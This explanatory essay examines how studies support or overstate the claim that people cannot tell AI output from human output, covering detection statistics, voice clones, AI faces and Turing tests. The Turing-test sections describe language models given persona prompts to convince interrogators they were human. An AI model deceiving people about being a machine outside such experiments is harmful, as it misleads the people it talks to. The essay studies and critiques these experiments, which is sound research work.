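# What it takes to show that people cannot tell AI output from human output

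## What does it mean to say that people cannot tell AI output from human output?

In many experiments, people called raters judge whether a text, picture, voice or chat partner is human or artificial. When raters do about as well as they would by guessing, researchers and journalists often conclude that people cannot tell AI output from human output. This conclusion matters for practical problems such as voice fraud, disinformation and cheating in coursework, and is also a rough sign of how capable AI systems have become.

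A typical example is *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, Queen Mary University of London's announcement of a study of synthetic speech. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues ran the study in October 2024 and reported it in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025). They cloned 40 speakers' voices from recordings with ElevenLabs' speech-synthesis tool, using about four minutes of speech per person. Fifty listeners in the UK then heard 80 single sentences, half from the people and half from the clones, and labelled each human or AI-generated. They labelled 62% of the human recordings and 58% of the clones as human. The researchers found no significant separation between the two and wrote that listeners "had no sensitivity to distinguish Human Voices and Voice Clones".

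### The terms a claim leaves out

The result depends on which AI voices are tested, although the headline covers AI voices in general. Listeners could not tell real recordings from the voices made by an ElevenLabs tool that copies a speaker. Lavan and colleagues also tested a second ElevenLabs tool, which builds a new voice from settings for gender, age and accent. On the same day, another 50 listeners could tell the difference, labelling 41% of those voices human, against 81% of the real recordings.

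The result also depends on how the recordings are prepared. The researchers regenerated clips with audible faults and removed breaths and background noise from both human and synthetic recordings. They reasoned that a real forger would also screen out bad takes. That is fair, but the cleaning may also have removed cues that a listener would have on an ordinary phone call. For written text, the result varies with the content. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of AI-written disinformation, readers correctly identified the origin of 58.6% of the fake items that AI had written, but only 44.6% of the truthful items it had written. For pictures, the result varies with the age of the model. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults identify images from early versions of the generator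 Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time.

How often people judge human output to be human also depends on what else they are shown. Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 human recordings in three experiments. Listeners labelled 81% of them human when the other voices were easily spotted synthetic ones, 62% when the others were clones, and 72% when both were included. Schnell (2026) argues in *Who Wrote This?* that there is no single kind of human writing to compare against, because a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist working in a second language write differently. AI writing also varies with the model's version, prompt, settings and later editing. A result for one pair of sources gives little guidance about untested pairs.

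The word "people" can also refer to very different groups of raters. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists studies in which people failed to separate AI text from human text. The raters were 600 online workers in one study, 45 mental-health clinicians in another, eight spine surgery faculty and fellows in another, and seven university instructors in another. A reader who sees only "people" in a summary cannot tell which group it means. Some raters do much better. People who use language models daily for writing identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy, according to the survey of earlier work in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026).

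Claims of this kind also tend to omit how large a difference would matter. Lavan and colleagues repeated their test with the same 120 recordings all mixed together. Listeners' score for separating clones from humans, where 0 means no separation, was 0.13 instead of 0.10, and this time it differed significantly from guessing. Whether listeners "could tell" depends on whether such a small separation matters for the purpose at hand. A complete claim would specify the raters, the system and its prompt, the human material, the task, and the largest departure from guessing that the claimant would ignore.

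### Three ways to put the question

In the simplest design, the rater sees or hears one item and labels it human or AI. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes this kind of judgment as a comparison with a cut-off, called the criterion. Each item gives the rater an impression of how machine-like it is, and the rater answers "AI" only if that impression is strong enough to pass the criterion. Two raters who are equally good at telling AI items from human ones can set different criteria. The more suspicious rater will correctly identify more AI items but will also mistake more human items for AI.

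In a forced-choice task, the rater is given a human output and an AI output together and must say which is which. The rater only has to pick the more machine-like of the two, so they need no criterion for how machine-like an output must be to count as AI. The task therefore measures only how well raters tell the sources apart, provided they have no bias such as favouring whichever item comes first.

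The subject began with live conversation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Researchers have run two modern forms of the test with language models. In one, the interrogator talks to a single partner and labels that partner human or machine, so the criterion matters again. In the other, the interrogator talks to a human and a machine side by side and chooses between them.

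Schnell stresses that conversation allows further questions. An interrogator can base each question on the last answer and return to a point that seemed odd. A reader of a finished essay has only the text, so people's failure to tell AI essays from human ones is weak evidence that they would also fail in a chat.

Turing compared the machine with a man attempting the same deception, not with a 50% standard. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Interrogators who are right 70% of the time can tell machine from person to some degree, so a machine could fulfil Turing's prediction without being indistinguishable from a person.

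### Scores from a single table

Suppose a rater labels 100 AI texts and 100 human texts one at a time, with these invented results:

| | Labelled "AI" | Labelled "human" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI texts | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Human texts | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here (60 + 70) / 200, or 65%. The hit rate is the share of AI texts that the rater labels AI, here 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of human texts that the rater labels AI, here 30%. The pass rate is the share of AI texts that the rater labels human, here 40%.

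Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into one measure of separation. The calculation uses a function z, which turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve in units of standard deviation, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.253 − (−0.524) ≈ 0.78

Response bias, written c, uses the same two numbers:

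c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ (0.253 − 0.524) ≈ 0.14

A c of 0 would mean that the rater leans neither way. The positive value here means that the rater leans slightly towards "human". The sign of c depends on what the researcher counts as a hit, though this choice doesn't affect d′. Lavan and colleagues counted a human voice that listeners called human as a hit, so their c of −0.29 for the clone experiment also means that listeners leaned towards "human".

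Accuracy mixes sensitivity with bias. A more cautious rater might label only 40 of the AI texts and 10 of the human texts "AI". Accuracy is again 65%, but d′ is 1.03 and c is 0.77, so this rater separates the two sources better and leans much more towards "human". Bias also complicates figures like the 54% that Das gives for recent image models. If that is a hit rate, it amounts to guessing only if people also call about 54% of genuine images AI. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is free of bias only if the impressions from both sources follow normal curves of equal spread, and researchers cannot check this from single-item labels.

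The same source gives a formula for comparing tasks. Expected accuracy in a two-way forced choice is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. The rater in the table, who is right on 65% of single items, should be right on about 71% of pairs. For Lavan and colleagues' listeners, the d′ of 0.10 for clones corresponds to about 53% of pairs correct, and the d′ of 1.30 for the other synthetic voices to about 82%.

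### Guessing, p-values and power

Whether a score of 53% or 55% differs from guessing is a statistical question, and answers to it repeatedly use the same five terms. The examples here assume a forced-choice test with independent judgments.

- **Chance level** is the accuracy to expect from pure guessing. It is 50% for a pair, and 25% if the rater must find one AI text among four.
- **The null hypothesis** is the assumption that a test puts on trial, usually that there is no effect. Here it is that the raters' true accuracy is exactly 50%.
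- **The p-value** is the probability of a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the one observed, if that hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were correct. With 55 right answers out of 100, p is 0.37; with 550 out of 1,000, it is about 0.002. By convention researchers call a result "significant" when p is 0.05 or less.
- **A confidence interval** gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For 55 out of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 64%; for 550 out of 1,000, from about 52% to 58%.
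- **Statistical power** is the probability that a study reaches the conclusion it is testing for when that conclusion is true. If raters' true accuracy is 55%, a study with 100 judgments has roughly a 14% chance of a significant result, and one with 1,000 judgments has about an 88% chance.

A small departure from 50% can therefore be well established. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges read pairs of documents, one by a writer who had seen a warning about AI detection and one by a writer who had not, and chose the one that seemed human. They picked the warned writer's document in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons. That is close to an even split, but p is 0.0002 if the responses are independent.

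The opposite mistake is to read a large p-value as proof that people were guessing. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this among 25 common misinterpretations, along with the belief that p is the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found these errors widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

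The clone experiment had a p-value of 0.100, and the mean and spread that Lavan and colleagues report imply a 95% confidence interval for d′ from about −0.02 to 0.22. This corresponds to a forced-choice accuracy between 49% and 56%. The data are consistent with both pure guessing and a small but real ability to hear the difference. Supporting the claim that any difference is too small to matter requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the departure from chance is smaller than a limit fixed in advance.

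### Identification, ratings and effects

Even a sound finding that people cannot tell AI output from human output leaves open two other claims that people often attach to it. One is that raters judge the two kinds of output to be equally good, trustworthy or moving. The other is that the two kinds have equal effects, for instance that an AI-written leaflet changes as many minds as a human-written one.

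People's ratings of a voice do not reliably show whether they can identify it as AI. Lavan and colleagues' listeners did not reliably tell voice clones from real people, but they rated the clones as more dominant (49.4 against 44.0 on a 100-point scale). The two sets of recordings evidently differed in some audible way, although listeners did not use the difference to label them correctly. Listeners also rated the synthetic voices they spotted easily as slightly more trustworthy than the real ones (57.9 against 53.8).

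Written work shows a similar split. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites a poetry experiment in which readers identified authorship with 46.6% accuracy and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Mehrotra (2026), in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, describes the same pattern for short stories, but the preference held only until readers learned who had written which story. Because ratings depend on both the text and what raters believe about its source, a study of quality has to report whether its raters knew who wrote each text.

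Measuring how AI output affects people requires a separate experiment. To study persuasion, a researcher would randomly assign people to read a human or an AI message, then compare the two groups' opinions. The researcher would not need to ask anyone to guess the author. Lavan and colleagues found voice clones indistinguishable from human voices, and on that basis suggest that AI voices can now affect listeners much as human voices do, for example by making a speaker seem more human to an opponent. That is plausible, but their experiments collected labels and ratings and did not measure any such effect. Persuasion also does not require deception, since a reader may know that a machine wrote an argument and still find it convincing.

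## Which score would show that people cannot tell?

Raters who label one item at a time show that they cannot tell AI output from human output when they label the same percentage of each "human". For example, a listener who hears no difference between real and synthetic voices may assume that most voices are real and answer "human" eight times out of ten. The listener then labels about 80% of the synthetic voices and about 80% of the real ones "human", and the 80% reflects only that assumption. Studies of this kind often report the pass rate, which is the percentage of AI items labeled "human", and treat 50% as the mark of an undetectable machine. That benchmark is right only if raters who cannot tell the difference choose each label equally often.

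### Comparing AI with real people

If half the items are human and half are AI, a rater's accuracy depends only on the gap between those two percentages:

accuracy = 50% + ½ × (human items labelled human − AI items labelled human)

A pass rate of 50% alone doesn't determine accuracy, which could be anywhere from 25% (if raters mistook every human item for AI) to 75% (if they recognised every human item).

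Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, reported two experiments in which each interrogator talked to a single partner. Jones and Bergen (2024) had already described the first experiment in a preprint with the same title. It had 500 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One group served as the human partners. The others were interrogators, and each had a five-minute text conversation with a person, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The researchers told GPT-4 to act like a young person who writes tersely, uses slang, makes occasional spelling mistakes and doesn't take the game very seriously.

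Interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 54% of games, with a 95% interval from 44% to 63%. Jones and Bergen concluded that people were no better than chance at identifying it, and based their paper's title on that conclusion. But interrogators judged real people human in 67% of games, and the 13-point gap was statistically significant (p = 0.017). If half their partners had been people and half GPT-4, interrogators would have been right about 57% of the time. Their d′ was about 0.34, which predicts 59% correct answers if they had seen a person and GPT-4 side by side.

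So these interrogators could tell GPT-4 from a person, though not well. In an equal mix, a partner they called human would have been a person about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. This is useful evidence of how weak people's detection was, but it does not support the title's claim that they cannot tell. The 2025 abstract is more careful than the preprint's and describes the result as a pass only "on some interpretations".

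The second experiment used undergraduates as interrogators and gave the same prompt to GPT-4o, a later model. Jones and colleagues found that GPT-4o passed 77% of the time and real people 71%. GPT-4o's rate is much further from 50% than GPT-4's 54%, but it is closer to the rate for real people in the same experiment. It is therefore closer to what we would expect if people could not tell.

An earlier test on a public website shows that a score close to 50% can mislead. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen tried many prompts. With the best one, players judged GPT-4 human in 49.7% of 855 games, but they judged real people human in 66% of games. The table below compares these results with those for the two kinds of ElevenLabs voice that Lavan and colleagues tested. The last column applies the formula above.

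| Test | AI labelled human | Real humans labelled human | Accuracy in an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, website players | 49.7% | 66% | 58% |
| GPT-4, Prolific workers | 54% | 67% | 57% |
| GPT-4o, undergraduates | 77% | 71% | 47% |
| Voices built from settings | 41% | 81% | 70% |
| Voice clones | 58% | 62% | 52% |

The pass rates of the two kinds of voice are about equally far from 50%, one nine points below and the other eight points above. But listeners picked out the voices built from settings fairly easily and could barely tell the clones from real speakers. This difference is visible only in the column for real humans.

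Jones and Bergen defended the 50% standard as better justified than the 30% pass rate that some people take from Turing's prediction, because at 50% interrogators are no better than chance at identifying machines. This holds if one looks only at the games with machines. But interrogators could reach 100% accuracy in those games by calling every partner a machine, so accuracy on AI items alone reflects their suspicion as well as their skill.

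In their 2023 paper, Jones and Bergen call the comparison with real people the more stringent test, but they also raise the objection that the machine has to deceive while the human need only be honest. Turing's game, in which a man and a machine both pretend to be women, would remove this imbalance, but it would also hide from interrogators that some partners might be machines. The objection has some force if the test is a contest that the machine deserves a fair chance of winning, but little if the question is whether people can tell, since real people who chat online are not usually pretending to be something they are not.

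A more practical difficulty is that the human figure, the share of humans judged to be human, can change. Jones and Bergen suggest that as people come to expect better AI, they will mistake more humans for machines. The voice experiments showed the same kind of shift within days. On the public website, some people also pretended to be bots for fun, which would have lowered the human figure and made GPT-4 look better by comparison. Other players met one AI after another because no one else was online, and began to expect machines. Jones and Bergen removed 2,104 of 6,845 games for this reason. A study therefore needs its own human figure, from the same raters under the same conditions.

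### A person and a machine side by side

In a forced choice, a judge who picks the machine as the human also rejects a real person, so the score already includes the human comparison and 50% is the right target. Jones and Bergen (2026) used this design in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, which circulated as a preprint in 2025 and appeared in *PNAS* in May 2026.

Each interrogator saw a split screen with two text conversations, one with a person and one with an AI system, both trying to convince the interrogator that they were human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose which one was human. Jones and Bergen expected this to be harder for the machine than a test in which the interrogator talks to only one partner, because interrogators can compare the machine with a real person rather than their idea of one. They also know that exactly one partner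 is a machine, so they cannot call both human. In earlier tests of this kind, interrogators had correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego (average age 21) and 158 Prolific workers (average age 39). Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human partner, and received no feedback after a round. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

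The main systems were GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta. Each played with two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it would take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona prompt added instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Both prompts also included recent news and facts that the human players would know, such as the term's psychology courses. The baselines were GPT-4o with the minimal prompt and ELIZA, which was included to check that interrogators could spot an obvious machine.

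Jones and Bergen define the AI's win rate as the share of games in which interrogators took it for the human. Interrogators were right in the other games, so a win rate of 45% means their accuracy was 55%.

| AI system | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% (74 of 107) | 76% (111 of 147) |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% (49 of 108) | 65% (90 of 139) |
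| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% (18 of 65) | 42% (32 of 76) |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal prompt | 26% (14 of 53) | 47% (33 of 70) |
| ELIZA | 18% (11 of 60) | 27% (20 of 73) |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% (9 of 54) | 25% (18 of 71) |

Undergraduates identified GPT-4.5 correctly in 72% of games when it had the minimal prompt, but in only 31% when it had the persona. Jones and Bergen argue that relying on a persona does not undermine the pass, because every AI system needs some instructions and a developer could train the same behaviour into a model. That is reasonable if the claim is about what these models can do. But the persona was the best of five prompts in an exploratory study, and the minimal prompt results show that telling a model to pass as human was not enough.

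Across both groups, GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73% of its games and LLaMa won 56%. LLaMa's score looks like the better sign that people cannot tell, since it is close to 50%. UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, described LLaMa as "statistically indistinguishable from the humans it was compared against".

But 56% is an average of two quite different results and doesn't describe either group well. Prolific workers chose LLaMa over the real person in 65% of games, so they were right in only 35%, and the 95% interval, about 28% to 44%, is entirely below chance. Undergraduates chose LLaMa in 45% of games, so they were right in 55%. Their interval is about 45% to 64%, so they may have been guessing or may have been right nearly two times in three. If the games are independent, a gap this large between the groups would arise by chance only about twice in a thousand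 studies. Even the pooled figure is weak support for the university's wording, since an exact test of 139 wins for LLaMa in 247 games gives a p-value of about 0.06.

Jones and Bergen suggest that students had more in common with their human partners and could ask about the latest slang or where to eat on campus. Whatever the reason, the result shows that a score near 50% can come from combining people who are right more than half the time with people who are wrong more than half the time. An overall score alone cannot rule this out.

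The longer replication, which used only Prolific workers, does not have this problem. Jones and Bergen recruited 205 of them for 396 games, each lasting 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

GPT-5 won 59% of its games (89 of 150), LLaMa 56% (84 of 151) and ELIZA 17% (16 of 95). For LLaMa, the 95% interval for interrogators' accuracy runs from about 37% to 52%. This is fairly good evidence that such interrogators do no better than guessing against LLaMa, even with 15 minutes to talk. It is much weaker evidence that they were guessing, because the interval also includes accuracies below 40%, which would mean choosing the machine over the person in more than six games out of ten. For GPT-5, the interval runs from about 33% to 49%, and the difference from chance was marginally significant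 after Jones and Bergen corrected for testing several hypotheses.

The replication does not clearly show whether the extra time helped. LLaMa's win rate among Prolific workers was nine points lower than in the five-minute games, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, which might be due to the longer conversations or to the change of model.

### When people choose the machine too often

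GPT-4.5's 73% is a pass by the usual standards. Interrogators were right only 27% of the time, which is far below the 70% in Turing's prediction and meets Jones and Bergen's criterion that they do no better than chance.

If interrogators could not distinguish GPT-4.5 from a person, they would have picked it as the human about half the time. They picked it in 185 of 254 games, and the 95% interval for its win rate runs from about 67% to 78%. Something in the conversations led them to favor the machine. Anyone who reversed the interrogators' verdicts would have identified the machine correctly 73% of the time.

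The d′ score shows the same thing. A forced-choice accuracy of 27% corresponds to a d′ of about −0.86. The minus sign means that interrogators drew the wrong conclusion from what they noticed. The size of the number shows how well they separated the two sources. It is the same for interrogators who are right 73% of the time, who can clearly tell the sources apart.

"People cannot tell" can therefore mean that people fail to identify the machine correctly, or that the machine's conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. The 73% score is very strong evidence for the first claim, but it is evidence against the second. Interrogators in the experiment could not have used the difference between the conversations to identify the machine, because they did not know that their verdicts tended to be wrong. Feedback might have let them discover this.

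The main statistical test in the paper could not distinguish pure guessing from consistent error. Jones and Bergen used a one-sided test of whether accuracy was significantly above 50%, and counted a model as passing if it was not, so either pattern would pass. The p-value of 0.99 for GPT-5 in the 15-minute study reflects accuracy well below chance, not a close match between model and human. A claim of indistinguishability needs limits on accuracy both above and below 50%.

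Jones and Bergen concede that a model that performs significantly differently from people might in one sense have failed a test of indistinguishability, even if it performs "better". They still treat a win rate above 50% as the stronger result.

Part of their case is statistical. Critics of the Turing test have long complained that a pass at 50% requires proof of no difference, when a researcher can always get "no significant difference" by running a small or careless study. A win rate significantly above 50% is a positive finding, which a small sample or careless interrogators would tend to hide. This is a good argument that people fail to identify the machine, but not that there is no difference to find, because a win rate above 50% is itself evidence of a difference.

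Jones and Bergen also argue that real people differ in how human they seem. If interrogators had to choose between two people, they might well prefer one for a warmer manner or a more distinctive way of writing, and nobody would conclude that the winner was not a person. On this view, a successful model only needs to seem more human than most of its competitors, just as it might write better poems than most people. They add that the human players might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had also told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

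This argument is harder to dismiss, because a win rate of 73% would mean little if plenty of ordinary people scored as highly against other people. Games between two humans would show how common such people are, but every game in the experiment set a person against a machine. Even if GPT-4.5 falls within the normal human range, interrogators still picked up on a difference between its games and those of the average participant.

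Jones and Bergen explain the result by arguing that the test measures how well a partner fits the interrogator's idea of a human or clashes with their idea of an AI. Interrogators most often cited style, such as a typo or "humanly" language, and the persona prompt gave the model that style. Some people chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. If this explanation is right, a win rate of 73% partly measures people's expectations in 2025, and it could change as people learn what AI conversation is like, even if the models stay the same.

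### Faces and voices that seem more human than real ones

Researchers had already found this pattern in pictures. Miller, Sutherland and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, showed that people judged AI-generated White faces to be human more often than photographs of actual White people, an effect they called "hyperrealism". In an experiment with 124 adults, those who made the most errors were also the most confident. Participants labelled the real faces human only about half the time, which alone might suggest guessing, but the higher rate for AI faces shows that they were not guessing.

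*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025) summarises Miller and colleagues' explanation. People find AI faces more average, more familiar and less memorable than real faces, and wrongly take these qualities as signs of a real person. Raters can evidently perceive the difference, but they draw the wrong conclusion from it, much as interrogators did with GPT-4.5.

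The effect does not extend to all artificial faces. According to Medical Xpress' *AI faces look more real than actual human face* (2023), it was absent for faces of people of colour, and the study's senior author, Amy Dawel, attributed this to training data with too many White faces. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026) reported the opposite result, with raters judging real faces real more often than synthetic ones. That study included Black, East Asian, South Asian and White faces, and its images came from a diffusion model, a newer type of generator than the StyleGAN2 system used for the earlier faces. Either change could account for the reversal. Other recent work also casts some doubt on the explanation based on averageness, because it found that how close a synthetic face is to the average does not reliably predict how real it seems.

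A below-chance result can easily be mistaken for guessing, as a study of children shows. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) tested 37 children aged six to ten on 128 items, which were short texts and pictures of objects, art and faces. The children judged whether each item came from a teacher or an AI, knowing that half came from each. Their average accuracy was 49%, compared with 59% for adults on the same task, and their mean d′ was −0.077.

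A child's d′ score is negative only if the child attributes SmartBot's items to Ms. Shelby more often than Ms. Shelby's own. Langer and colleagues attribute the negative score to a bias towards calling things human, but a general bias leaves d′ at 0.

The overall effect is tiny. Given the spread of the children's scores, the 95% interval for mean d′ runs from about −0.15 to just below 0. The researchers also chose a one-sided test after seeing that the scores were below chance, which halved the p-value from roughly 0.04 to the reported 0.02.

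Children were right about 54% of the objects, significantly better than chance, but only 43% of the faces, significantly worse than chance. Reversing their answers for faces would make them right about 57%. The overall 49% therefore combines pictures that children tended to get right with pictures that they tended to get wrong, much as LLaMa's 56% combined two groups of people. Children's 51% accuracy for art was the only one of the four results that did not differ significantly from chance.

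Results for voices have so far been different. Lavan and colleagues looked for hyperrealism and did not find it. Clones came close to the real recordings in the first experiment, and closer still when all the voices appeared together, where listeners labelled 70% of clones and 72% of real speakers human. Ratings of how real each voice sounded, on a scale from 0 to 100, were also very close in the first experiment, at 56.6 for clones and 57.6 for real speakers. These results come much nearer to showing that people cannot tell than GPT-4.5's 73% does. The finding may depend on the setting. *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors* (2025), a study of AI-generated mindfulness exercises, reports contrasting results and suggests that a calm synthetic voice may sound especially human when it leads a relaxation exercise.

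Even for clones, the close match is between averages. When Lavan and colleagues compared each speaker with their clone, some clones sounded more real than the original and others much less real. They did not test these differences formally, and each voice was represented by a single short sentence, so some of the variation is probably noise. If any of it is not noise, listeners could hear a difference between particular speakers and their clones, even though the averages were almost equal.

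## Why is a score near chance not enough, and what test would be?

A small study can miss a real ability to tell AI output from human output, so a score that does not differ significantly from chance does not prove that people were guessing, though researchers often treat it as proof. To support the claim that people cannot tell, researchers need an equivalence test or a Bayesian counterpart, both of which require them to specify how large a difference from chance would count as real.

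The medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, described a typical case, a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding. A calculation had suggested that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it included only 100. Even if one treatment was better by a worthwhile amount, the trial had just a 5% chance of finding a significant difference. The researchers found none and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval allowed for cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

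The error is still common. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 psychology articles from 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 76% to 85% of the articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as a sign that the effect did not exist.

### Non-significant results in studies of AI output

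In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) coached GPT-4 to write Hebrew poetry for seven months in a workshop format. Then 50 humanities students and graduates each judged six poems, three by the model and three by established poets, without knowing that the split was even. They labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems "human". Their average accuracy over the 300 judgments was 51%, with a p-value of 0.75 and a 95% interval from 44.8% to 57.2%. The paper reports these results under the heading "Machine poetry is indistinguishable from human poetry".

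The interval doesn't support that heading. It includes 50% but also 57%, which is about what interrogators would have scored against GPT-4 in Jones and Bergen's first Prolific experiment. In that experiment, the difference between GPT-4 and real people was statistically significant. If the poetry readers' true accuracy were 55%, a study of this size would have only about a one-in-three chance of a significant result. Tohar and colleagues are more careful in their discussion, where they write that they found "no detectable separation" and note that six poems per reader is very few.

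A large number of judgments does not always solve the problem. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports 2,318 judgments of short news texts. Participants on the researchers' website, JudgeGPT, moved a slider between 0 ("certainly machine") and 100 ("certainly human"). The average positions for human and machine texts did not differ significantly (p = 0.38), and the researchers answer their title's question with "they cannot".

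However, about 98% of the texts in their collection were machine-written. If the judgments followed the same split, only about 46 of them concerned human texts, and the precision of a comparison depends mostly on the smaller group. Loth and colleagues report a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, but their test statistic gives that figure only if the two groups were equal in size. With 46 judgments of human texts and 2,272 of machine texts, the same statistic implies a difference of about 0.13, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.16 to 0.42. On the similar scale of d′, interrogators separated GPT-4 from real people with a score of 0.34, so the JudgeGPT data do not rule out a larger difference than that.

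Loth and colleagues add that the result holds for the human texts alone. But an average near the middle of the slider for human texts can't show whether people can tell them from AI texts unless it is compared with the average for AI texts. The published counts are also hard to reconcile. If 1,054 participants had each rated at least five texts, as the paper states, there would be at least 5,270 judgments.

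### Counting studies that found nothing

*Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a systematic review by Mark Louie Ramos, covers 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026. In 17 of them, with 2,285 raters in total, the researchers doubted that people could detect AI output better than chance. Six studies came to the opposite conclusion, and seven took no clear position.

Accuracy in the 17 doubtful studies ranged from 28% to 67%, and neither extreme is good evidence of guessing. The 28% comes from 20 university instructors who tried to recognise machine translations from English into Arabic. It is a hit rate, the share of machine translations they identified correctly, so a strong tendency to answer "human" could have produced it whether or not they could tell the difference. The 67% comes from six athletes and coaches who judged half-marathon training plans. With so few raters, the 95% interval runs from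 about 30% to 90%. Two other studies had only seven and eight raters.

Ramos also calculated a 95% interval for each of 34 accuracy estimates, since some studies supplied more than one. Eight intervals were entirely above 50%, one was entirely below, and 25 included 50%. Ramos concludes that people in general do not distinguish AI content from human content "reliably better than chance".

That conclusion partly repeats the error of the individual studies. Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size, however many items each rater judged. By this method, 20 raters must average more than 72% for their interval to exclude 50%, eight raters must average more than 85%, and two raters can never exclude it. In one of the 30 studies, two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Their interval still includes 50%, even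 though they were clearly not guessing.

Ramos also reports that average accuracy, weighted by the number of raters, was 58% across seven studies of application statements, manuscripts and academic essays. None of the seven had an interval entirely above 50%, but applying the same method to all 178 raters together gives an interval from about 51% to 65%. The tasks differed a good deal, so this is only a rough indication, but it suggests that raters did somewhat better than chance even though no single study could show it.

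Altman and Bland describe the same pattern in 24 trials of drugs given to dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five trials had a significant result, yet all 24 together showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Doctors were slow to recognise the benefit because most individual trials seemed to show none.

Another weakness of counting studies is that one study can contain opposite results. Ramos places Lavan and colleagues' voice experiments among the six studies in which people could tell AI output from human output. This is right for the voices the researchers built from settings, but not for the clones.

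The review's abstract makes a weaker claim that the evidence supports much better, that people are "generally unreliable detectors". An admissions officer who is right 58% of the time should not accuse applicants of using AI, even though 58% is better than guessing.

### Why power calculated afterwards adds little

Some researchers add a power calculation to a non-significant result. In *Distinguishing Between AI-Generated and Human-Written Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS) Personal Statements* (Menon, Solomon and colleagues, 2025), four ear, nose and throat surgeons and four attorneys rated ten personal statements for surgical training, five of them written by ChatGPT. Ratings of the AI and human statements did not differ significantly, and the researchers concluded that AI statements may be hard to distinguish from real ones. They did not report how often the reviewers identified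 the AI statements. The study's power was only 14.1%, meaning it had a 14.1% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference in the ratings if one existed.

The 14.1% figure means the study could easily have missed a real difference. It does not show which differences are consistent with the data, and a higher figure would not have shown that the statements were equally good.

*The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) criticizes the common practice of calculating "observed power", which is the power a study would have if the true effect were exactly the one observed. Observed power depends entirely on the p-value. In a simple one-sided test at the 0.05 level, a p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of 50%, and larger p-values always give less. Reporting low observed power alongside a non-significant result therefore adds no information.

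Menon and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming a medium effect instead of using the observed one. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) defends such calculations, citing earlier warnings that the case against observed power does not apply to every power analysis done after data collection. That is a fair point when the aim is to describe what a study could detect.

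But Hoenig and Heisey show that power for an assumed effect is also a poor guide to what the data have ruled out. In their example, a study estimates an effect of 2 with a standard error of about 1.03, where the standard error measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another. The result is just short of significant. The 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so an effect of 4 is still compatible with the data, even though the study had a 97% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

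A confidence interval shows how large a difference the data allow. In Menon and colleagues' study, reviewers rated how much they would like to interview each applicant, and the AI statements averaged 3.40 out of 5 and the human ones 3.30. The reported test statistic implies a 95% interval for the difference (AI minus human) of about −0.4 to 0.6 points. The reviewers may therefore have had no preference, or they may have preferred either source by around half a point.

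### How an equivalence test works

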